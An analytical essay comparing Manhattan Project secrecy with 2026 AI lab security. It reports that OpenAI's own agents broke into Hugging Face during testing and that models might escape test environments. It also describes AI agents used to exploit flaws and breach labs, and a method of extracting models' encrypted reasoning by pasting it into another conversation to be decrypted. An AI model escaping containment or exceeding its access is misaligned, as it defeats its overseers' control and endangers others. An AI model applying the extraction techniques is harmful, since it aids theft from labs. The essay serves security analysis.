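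Thousands of contractors also held parts of the secret. The Army inspected how they stored documents and reviewed their recruiting, their letters and the statements they filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they sold shares. When a contract ended, security officers made sure the firm returned its classified papers or protected them properly.

Soviet intelligence found sources at Berkeley, Chicago, New York and Los Alamos, so isolation did not decide where spying occurred. It may have had more effect on how spies worked, since sources near a Soviet consulate or a local Communist Party branch could contact their handlers more easily. A lab in San Francisco is much more like the wartime laboratories in Chicago and Berkeley than like Los Alamos, so it cannot count on the other side losing track of a source for half a year.

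### What a lab employee could read

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express published in November 2026. The investigation relied on five people familiar with the company's practices. Such broad access is nearly the opposite of the Army's rule. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that a single repository makes it easier to work across all of a company's code, but does not separate projects as individual repositories do.

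OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service that Microsoft owns, and on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In 2023 an outsider broke into its systems and took details about GPT-4, then its best model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If both accounts are right, any employee could have read those details. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members, warning that China could infiltrate the company.

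For years the code was so large and disorganized that an intruder would have struggled to find anything useful, which gave it some protection. AI agents can now search it quickly. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding the recorder, allegedly used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. In 1944, an employee who wanted to know about another group's work had to ask someone, who might have reported the question. An employee with a search tool doesn't have to ask a colleague, though the company can keep a record of the searches.

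OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models, or the weights. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* cites people familiar with the company's systems who described the monorepo as a large store of algorithmic secrets that make the models faster and more efficient. They agreed that it probably does not hold the weights. Both descriptions could be true of a very large repository, and outsiders cannot check which secrets are in it.

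Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, whose current and former employees have talked to reporters. It is a poor guide to security at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which may be more careful or may have had fewer of their leaks reported.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Hacktron, a small security company, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 to show that it could. On 23 July its researchers found a flaw in the software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. They tried to get Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to write code that would exploit it, but failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a way to exploit the flaw. The researchers obtained OpenAI employees' login credentials and used them to reach OpenAI's monorepo. They proposed a harmless change to one file as proof and stopped. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information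 about private repositories and of code changes.

The whole operation took less than 72 hours and used less than $3,000 worth of AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). OpenAI paid the team a $6,500 reward.

In October another security start-up, Cathedral, reported that it had broken into Anthropic through flaws in business software from other companies. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days without success, and its AI agents then got in within twelve hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Reuters reported that employees discussed sensitive details of models in some of the messages.

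Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or weights. It said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, so alarming results are good advertising for it. But Alex Stamos, an experienced security chief who reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*, thought that they were significant and that Anthropic could have done much better.

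Infobae concludes that each lab works like two companies, one that builds models behind strong defences and another that pays salaries and sends messages with ordinary business software. On this view, the intruders entered through the second company and the first one's defences held. However, nobody tested those defences. Hacktron chose to stop, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and the hidden recorder was in a conference room. These cases are good evidence that state attackers could read a lab's office messages, but weak evidence about whether they could reach its weights.

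### Restrictions since 2025

OpenAI began to separate knowledge more strictly after it accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes a practice called "information tenting", under which employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for. Only those with access to the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry during development, could discuss it with one another. The company also kept internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that OpenAI put fingerprint readers on its doors, and suggests that the changes may have been a response to Meta's attempts to hire its researchers as well as to China.

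A tent around one project does little to protect code that the whole company shares, as Hacktron found a year later. OpenAI tightened its rules again in August 2026, after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reuters reported that the head of product development moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI cut back permanent permissions for staff and software, removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and improved its security logs. By November it was training its frontier models on computers cut off from the internet, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes. This was mainly to stop models from escaping, but it also makes the computers harder for intruders to reach.

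The changes added significant cost and delay to research. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders cannot sacrifice speed for security, even against the country's greatest adversaries. OpenAI's decision in August is a counterexample, although the company made it only in response to an embarrassing attack by its own agents.

Few people in the industry want security as strict as it was at Los Alamos. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, argued that the extreme compartmentation of secret government programs would reduce the labs' productivity too much, and that their engineers do not want to move to the desert. Lisa Thiergart is not opposed to strict security, as she helps lead a task force on reaching SL5. Los Alamos scientists made similar complaints, but most of them stayed because of the war, whereas an AI engineer who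 dislikes the rules can move to a nearby competitor.

Fewer people may need to live under such rules than the comparison with Los Alamos suggests. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs does not require direct access to the best model's full weights, so only small groups would need the tightest isolation.

### Where the weights sit

Those small groups are not the only people near the weights, because labs run much of their work on computers that belong to cloud companies. A set of weights passes through several stages, and each one creates copies:

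1. During training, thousands of chips in a data centre each hold part of the model and update it together. At intervals the system saves a full copy to storage, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work.
2. After training, researchers load the model on other computers to adjust and test it. In 2025 Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected labs to end this.
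3. When the model goes on sale, each group of servers that answers customers holds its own copy. A popular model therefore runs in many places at once.

Encryption can protect a model's weights in storage or on their way between buildings, but they have to be decrypted before chips can run the model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* identifies the need to keep weights online for use as the main difference between protecting them and protecting other valuable software. Most copies of a commercial model are in use all day, so they can't be locked away between uses as a bomb design could.

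On rented computers, people outside the lab might also reach a decrypted copy. The cloud company's administrators run the software underneath the lab's, and its technicians replace broken disks. The makers of the chips and networking equipment write the software built into them. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI's research computers rely on a Microsoft service to check who is logging in. OpenAI adds its own controls, such as permissions that expire and extra protection for unreleased weights, but a serious flaw in the Microsoft service could undermine some of them.

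In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which is used to authenticate logins, to read the email of senior American officials, including the Secretary of Commerce. Nobody has publicly linked that breach to an AI lab, but it shows that a theft from a supplier can expose its customers' files.

Like AI labs that rent computers, the wartime bomb project had outsiders inside its security boundary, because private companies ran Oak Ridge and Hanford. But the government owned those plants, the bomb project was their only user, and the Army cleared the workers. A cloud company has thousands of other customers and sets its own hiring rules. A lab can ask for a separate cluster and for limits on who may enter it, but it has to negotiate these terms with the cloud company, whereas General Groves could order such measures at the wartime plants.

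Renting also has advantages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have protected large data centres for many years, and a lab with a few thousand employees would struggle to match their security teams. A lab is probably safer from ordinary criminals on their machines than on its own. But a foreign intelligence service has more people and suppliers to approach when a lab rents. The cloud company can reduce that problem with confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data encrypted in a computer's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The lab still has to trust whoever made the hardware.

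### Data centres abroad

Some of the new data centres are outside the United States. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and several partners announced that they would build one in Abu Dhabi. The technical security measures are the same there, but a foreign government controls the police, the courts and the land. It can order local employees to cooperate and can enter the building openly.

In most of its analysis, RAND assumed that a thief would work secretly from another country. It warned that labs would find it much harder to protect weights from intelligence services that use state power in their own country. Its list of 38 ways to steal weights includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. Both are unlikely in a friendly country, but a lab's data centre abroad may not have the protection against them that the FBI gives a lab in California.

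OpenAI has said, in a document on its partnerships with other governments, that access to its models requires its direct approval and that some models may not be suitable for some sites. A lab that sends abroad only models it has sold for a year or more loses much less from a theft there, because rivals can by then train an equally good model more cheaply. The lab will face commercial pressure to relax that policy, because customers near the foreign site will want the newest model too.

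The Manhattan Project had a foreign site, a British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who worked there, visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944. Groves refused him another visit in 1945 because he thought May had already learned more than he needed to, though he did not suspect him of spying. That year May gave a Soviet officer small samples of enriched uranium. The Americans discovered this only after a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected with documents. Groves could limit what May saw in Chicago, but he had no control over May's contacts in Montreal because May worked for a foreign partner.

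### Stealing in person and over a network

Every known theft from the wartime bomb project relied on someone who worked on it, and usually on a courier. Both risked arrest, and Soviet intelligence had to find, persuade and manage each source, so it could make only a few attempts at a time. Thieves working over a network need nobody on site and can stay in a country that will not extradite them. If one attempt fails, they can easily try again.

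Networks increase exposure mainly by allowing more attempted attacks. A defence that stops 98 percent of attempts will probably fail against a hundred independent ones. AI models may also suddenly make attacks more likely to succeed. Hacktron's attack failed one day and worked the next because a better model had come out, while OpenAI's defences stayed the same. The operation's cost put it in the second-lowest of RAND's five classes of attacker, although the researchers were skilled and did not include their own time in that cost.

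Cutting computers off from the internet would bring remote attempts back down, but it would give spies more reason to recruit insiders. It would also do nothing to protect secrets that people discuss aloud within range of a device like the recorder at OpenAI.

The evidence about on-site theft is much thinner. RAND's experts mostly agreed on how feasible familiar kinds of hacking are but disagreed widely about physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers and recruiting people. They did agree that insiders are a serious danger. When a lab closes off its networks, more of its remaining risk therefore comes from the routes that experts understand least.

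### Watching a large file

Labs have one clear advantage over a weapons program. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and a lab can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Suppose a five-terabyte file is in a data centre whose outgoing connection carries one gigabyte per second. A thief who controlled that connection could copy the file in under an hour and a half. If the lab limited the connection to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 58 days, giving the lab that long to notice. The slower connection could still send customers more than 150,000 words every second.

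These figures are only illustrative, and a limit of this kind has gaps. A thief who controlled twenty sites could take a different part of the file from each and finish in about three days. Services that send out images or video need faster connections. Somebody could also carry a disk out of the building, so the lab has to control physical access too. Still, Groves had no comparable safeguard. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model.

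A lab can also restrict access to the weights file itself. The copy-resistant software that SL3 requires lets staff use a model without reading its weights, and it can log each request. Los Alamos could not restrict Fuchs in the same way, because he could not calculate how implosion would work without understanding the bomb.

All of this depends on keeping few copies, because the limits may not apply to an extra copy on a test machine or a researcher's laptop. AI Frontiers notes that someone with unrestricted access can easily copy even a terabyte-sized file, and RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes a thief could use.

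None of this protects the method for training a model, which can be simple enough to reveal in a conversation. RAND adds that many more people need to know a model's architecture, the structure chosen before training begins, than need to read its weights. To protect these secrets, labs have to rely on the Army's need-to-know rule, which OpenAI was still moving towards in 2026.

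## Products, customers and release schedules

Limits on outgoing data can greatly slow the theft of a weights file, but a lab has to let its model's answers out because it sells them. The Manhattan Project had no customers during the war, whereas frontier labs' models answer questions from over a billion people and run inside other companies' software. Rivals can learn from the answers. Suppliers, outside testers and business partners have access that the lab cannot fully supervise. The labs also publish papers and documentation, partly to win customers and staff.

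Testing a weapon also reveals information about it. In 1949 American aircraft collected airborne debris which showed that the Soviet Union had tested a plutonium bomb. But a foreign power had to wait for a test, and there were few of them, while anyone with an account can question a commercial AI model all day.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the replies, then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the same replies. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write exercises for it. Labs distill their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider distilling a lab's model needs accounts and enough money to send many prompts.

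Current models work through a problem in intermediate steps, which labs call reasoning or a chain of thought, and the finished answer leaves out much of this work. The steps are valuable training material because they show how the model reached its answer, so labs hide them or show customers only a summary. Much of the contest between labs and distillers in 2026 was over these hidden steps.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies reach it through resellers, who use accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its reply. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with those of unrelated customers. When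 Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

By September the list had grown to seven Chinese labs. This table combines the February figures with those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together |
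| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
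| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

The periods differ in length, and not every exchange became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Even so, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, more than five times the total Anthropic had counted for DeepSeek's entire earlier campaign. Better detection may explain some of the growth.

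Anthropic gives no September count for the remaining two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, apparently to collect users' conversations.

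Outsiders cannot check these attributions. Anthropic bases them on internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, and says it has high confidence in them. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which it thinks the findings justify. OpenAI and Google have made similar claims. In February OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models. The same month Google described frequent attempts to copy its Gemini models but named no group, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

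OpenAI published its fullest account of a single campaign on 30 September. Activity began at a low level on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI linked the pattern to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it shut down by 28 July. OpenAI attributed the core of the cluster to people associated with Moonshot but did not identify who ran the rest.

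OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke its encryption. OpenAI encrypts a model's reasoning and sends it to the customer's software as a block, which the software returns with the next request. The campaign's operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write out the contents. Moonshot and DeepSeek had used much the same method on Claude. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not say how often the operators succeeded.

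In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the labs. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists six companies, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list. The agencies think the campaigns are the core of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government likely knows about them, but they do not claim that Beijing directs them. The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and it connects that work with DeepSeek's R1, which came out in early 2025. China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn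 authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his post). The advisory repeats the claim, and Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's campaign was aimed at its Opus models, and mentions attempts on Fable only by Zhipu. Because of the June licence order, Fable had been on sale for about three weeks at most when K3 came out. That may still have been long enough, since MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours when one was released during its campaign.

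### What a distiller gets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities the lab never put on sale. Distillation produces a different model, which learns mainly what the distiller's questions covered. The distiller needs a reasonably good student model to begin with, as well as chips and engineers, and has to repeat the process for each new release. Distillation doesn't reveal how the lab trained the original model, so most algorithmic secrets stay secret.

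Distillation doesn't transfer the lab's safeguards, however. Claude refuses many requests for help with weapons or hacking, but a student model trained on its harmless answers doesn't learn those refusals, and may even pick up the dangerous skills. Anthropic says that in its own research, models distilled from a frontier model got better at biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. It also says that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can produce a large improvement. Both findings come from unpublished experiments by a company with a stake in the results, so they deserve some caution.

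OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on how much hiding a model's reasoning matters. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The first copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the second saw only the summarised reasoning and answers that a customer sees. After the first round of training, the first copy usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing OpenAI tried, and with less computing the second copy did better, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of hacking skills. These results suggest that the protection is modest and that a student can learn a good deal from ordinary answers alone.

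Distillation therefore doesn't fit well into a measure of exposure based on separate attempts that succeed or fail. Each answer helps the distiller a little, and closing an account delays it by a few hours. The agencies say distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, but they don't say by how much. They also point out that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent to obtain distilled data. Anthropic says that distillation on this scale still requires advanced chips.

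The agencies advise labs to alter their answers subtly when they suspect a distiller, so that the student model learns less. This tactic would have been familiar to Soviet intelligence. Distillers run quality checks and spread their questions across several American models, much as Moscow relied on two sources for the implosion design. If a lab wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer gets a worse answer, a problem Groves's officers never had to consider.

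### Vendors, testers and partners

Customers connect their programs to a lab's model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer. Anyone who steals the key can use the model as that customer. Distillers often use stolen keys, and ordinary criminals steal them too. In one case Anthropic describes, hackers took a company's key from a software vendor and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lab can watch for unusual activity, but it cannot make thousands of companies protect their keys.

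Middlemen also make distillation harder to prevent. Distillers spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and the cloud companies that also offer Claude, so no single firm saw all of it. In the autumn, OpenAI was still working to give the versions of its models that partners host the same protection against extraction as the versions it hosts itself. A lab can also do little about a routing service that records legitimate conversations and sells them.

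Suppliers can also weaken security inside a lab. Hacktron, which broke into OpenAI in July, said the flaw it found could have given it full access to the staff's Slack messages. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* investigation, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) quote Hacktron researcher Mohan Pedhapati: "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" The comparison is a bit unfair, since the Manhattan Project also depended on thousands of contractors, but the Army inspected their filing cabinets, while a lab mostly has to accept a vendor's standard terms.

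Outside testers can make labs safer by finding a model's weaknesses, sometimes before anyone else does. In July, independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that they could pass a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model would write it out in plain text. The researchers told the companies, which fixed the flaw.

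### Publishing what a rival could use

AI research grew out of universities, where people publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture because it attracts staff and produces ideas. Much of what they release would be classified in a weapons program, but the harm from this openness is not always easy to find. The paper on extracting encrypted reasoning is dated 10 August, after OpenAI had shut down the July campaign, so the campaign's operators cannot have learned the method from the finished paper. Public information can also help the defender. Anthropic traced one campaign to Moonshot by matching details in the requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and it checked MiniMax's activity against that company's published product plans.

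Weapons programs have published too. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government released an outline history of the Manhattan Project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had been working on it since 1944, and President Truman personally approved its release. The history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth 1945), described how the project produced plutonium, separated uranium by gaseous diffusion and by electromagnets, and organised the work on the bomb itself.

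The project's leaders published an official account partly for democratic reasons. They had spent a great deal of public money in secret, and they thought citizens ought to understand a weapon that would change world politics. As Smyth later recalled, security officials also argued that too many people knew too much for complete secrecy to last, and that a fairly full official account would limit what anyone else could say. Von Hippel's *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* quotes Groves's preface, which presented the book as all the scientific information the public could safely have. Groves also worried that without an official account, leaks would start a fight among scientists that ended up in Congress.

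The Soviet Union published a Russian edition of the Smyth Report in 1946. The book showed Soviet engineers the scale of the American effort, listed the problems they would have to solve, and served as a textbook for thousands of newcomers. Groves had judged secrets by their technical detail, and by that standard the book gave little away. His critics thought that knowing which general approaches had worked would save a rival the most time, and the historian Michael Gordin thinks they were more right than Groves.

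Published information is hard to take back. The August 1945 text of the Smyth Report mentioned that fission products had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running, because they absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. The edition that Princeton University Press published soon afterwards omitted the sentence. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but included the sentence word for word. They had evidently compared the two versions, so the deletion would have shown them what the Americans regretted saying.

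The Army's report left out implosion, but Fuchs and Hall had already given that to Moscow. The Soviets used the published outline and the stolen details together, and each made the other more useful. A state that wants an AI lab's training methods can likewise combine papers and product documentation with what a talkative employee tells it. Each release gives that state more public material, whereas the Army published only once, after the bombing of Japan, when surprise was no longer needed.

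### Deadlines and release dates

The Manhattan Project worked towards a single goal under wartime pressure. In 1945 its leaders hurried to test the plutonium bomb before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. After the war, the government could reconsider the security shortcuts Groves had taken to save time, as it did in Oppenheimer's case.

Labs release new models every few weeks or months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, and would have released another model in between if its researchers had not raised security concerns. Labs need to test each model for dangerous abilities, on systems that are safe for such tests, and the release schedule limits the time they have. They tend to postpone less urgent repairs until after a release, when the next release is already close.

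Frenkel and colleagues report that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new precautions followed. Two employees said staff had raised such concerns for months and had also asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety.

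In a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express, five people said that some OpenAI staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that some left meetings with leaders and the board thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often altered these tools without checking whether the changes created vulnerabilities. These accounts fit Will DePue's remark that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

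OpenAI denies neglecting security. Its spokeswoman Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the security program "doing its job". The company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the *Times* that OpenAI takes every concern seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" in improving its security, and that it had slowed some development.

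Most of the accusers are anonymous, and employees whose warnings led to no action have more reason to contact a reporter than those whose warnings led to problems being quietly fixed. The emails about testing also concerned containing models rather than keeping out spies. Still, the *Times* saw the messages itself, and if agents can escape from a test environment, a foreign intelligence service could probably enter it without much difficulty. DePue's remark is an opinion about the whole industry and is not evidence about particular decisions at OpenAI.

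One advantage of frequent releases is that a lab can include a new defence in its next model. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about two months newer. A weapons program could not protect a leaked bomb design with a later release. OpenAI's tests covered only the attacks it thought to try, and distillers had found new ones after every earlier fix.

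### What customers pay for

Sales also pay for defence. One percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $330 million, more than thirty times the budget RAND assigns to an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence agency. This comparison overstates the lab's advantage, because a defender has to guard every route and the attacker picks one. But a small company with no product could not have caught the resellers. Finding them took a team of investigators and records of a great deal of ordinary use to compare with theirs. The Treasury funded the Manhattan Project, so it did not need customers to pay for its security, whereas a private lab can use revenue to make up for part of the government funding it lacks.

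AI labs have a commercial reason to protect their secrets, because their managers can expect to lose sales if a competitor gets their best method. OpenAI tightened its internal rules after DeepSeek's success in 2025 and assigned more people to protect its networks and data centres, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. This motive is weaker when the theft mainly harms others. If a foreign army copied a model for its own use and never sold it, the lab would keep its customers, and the harm would fall on the country.

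A state that can pay for access to a model has less reason to steal it. Anthropic found operators whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian intelligence using Claude throughout a spying campaign against Ukrainian and European governments. They used it to write and repair malware, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, without needing the model's weights or the chips to run them.

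Renting a model has a drawback for spies, because its owner can see how they use it. Anthropic shut the Russian operation down and published its methods. It learned even more, by accident, from the distillers. Moonshot had been passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. One of those customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of one man's movements around Chengdu. DeepSeek passed on working passwords for a Russian government database in the same way. The bomb project had no comparable source of Soviet files.

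Access to the most dangerous models is more restricted. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the general public, and by September it had seen no attempt to distil the model. Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. It turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, whose defences it thought were weaker. OpenAI said in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. A model with few or no customers is much closer to a weapons secret, and distillers get little or nothing from it. A state that wants its abilities has to steal the weights, recruit an insider or build its own model.

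## Private firms under state security rules

Keeping a dangerous model off the market removes its customers, but a private company still guards it, and by its own rules. Describing labs as private and weapons programs as governmental mixes two questions: who owns the organisation, and whose security rules it follows. American companies have run bomb plants and built fighter aircraft under government rules since the 1940s, while some government laboratories do no secret work at all. All four combinations exist:

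| Owner | State secrecy rules? | Example | What happened there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Yes | Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre | Klaus Fuchs passed an MI5 review and went on spying |
| Private | Yes | Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which build American military aircraft | Chinese officers spent years copying aircraft files |
| Government | No | Fermilab, a US particle-physics laboratory near Chicago | Physicists from many countries publish the results, so a spy has little to steal |
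| Private | No | OpenAI | A hacker read staff messages about GPT-4 in 2023 |

Boeing and Lockheed Martin are cleared contractors, private firms that the government allows to hold classified information if they follow its security rules. Los Alamos is harder to classify as state or private because the government owned the site and the University of California ran it from 1943 to 2006.

### Payrolls in the Manhattan Project

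Groves first planned to make the Los Alamos scientists Army officers. Oppenheimer went along with this, but physicists he wanted to recruit, including Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, refused to work in a military laboratory. The scientists went on the University of California's payroll instead, and the university official who signed the contract did not know what the laboratory was for. At Hanford, the chemical company Du Pont built and ran the plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar. At both sites, the Army decided which employees to clear and what they could tell one another.

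The Manhattan Project's losses to Soviet spies had little to do with whether the spies worked for the government or a private firm. David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer at Los Alamos were soldiers, as was George Koval at Oak Ridge. The Army drafted Theodore Hall while he was working at Los Alamos, and Fuchs came with the British team. Russell McNutt worked for a private firm, Kellex, which designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. According to Vassiliev's notes from Soviet archives, McNutt gave plans of the plant to Julius Rosenberg. Soviet intelligence wanted him to take a job at Oak Ridge, where he would have learned more, but he declined. Historians have not identified a Soviet spy at Hanford, the largest site that a private company ran.

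All these people worked under the same Army rules. What they could give away depended on what their jobs let them see.

### How a company gets clearance

American contractors now work under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush set up in 1993. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects most of the 12,000 or so cleared sites. A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work, and it gets one in four steps:

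1. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance sponsors the company, because it needs the company for a classified job. A company cannot apply on its own.
2. The company signs an agreement to follow the government's security manual and to let inspectors in.
3. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats obtain personal clearances.
4. It declares its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, and the agency decides whether a foreign interest could influence how it handles secrets.

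A company with foreign owners can still be cleared for classified work. If a foreign investor holds a modest stake and has no seat on the board, a board resolution may be enough to bar the investor from classified matters. If the investor can appoint directors, the agency usually requires cleared Americans on the board and a committee to oversee security. A company under foreign control can sometimes keep its clearance by giving the owner's votes to cleared US citizens. The American arm of BAE Systems, a British company, works for the Pentagon under a special agreement of this general kind.

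State-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have invested in leading AI labs. Anthropic would probably need only the lighter remedies for foreign ownership, since its founders hold a majority of the votes. Google DeepMind would be harder to bring under US security rules because it has its headquarters in London and a British chief executive, and normally only US citizens can hold personal security clearances.

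The government can suspend a company's facility clearance, which stops it from winning new classified contracts. This gives inspectors strong leverage over Lockheed Martin, which earns most of its money from governments. They would have much less leverage over a lab with thousands of commercial customers.

### Aircraft files and Su Bin

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with a home in Canada, owned Lode-Tech, an aircraft cable harness company with a handful of employees. Air Force OSI's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* describes how he made contacts across the defence industry and used them to learn about protected technology. From October 2008 to March 2014 he worked with two Chinese military officers who were breaking into the networks of American defence companies, including Boeing.

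The officers could get into a network, but prosecutors argued that without Su they would not have known whom to target or what to steal. In January 2010 one of them sent him lists of the files on several servers, and Su sent back a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted. He also named targets, translated documents and wrote reports on their value, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).

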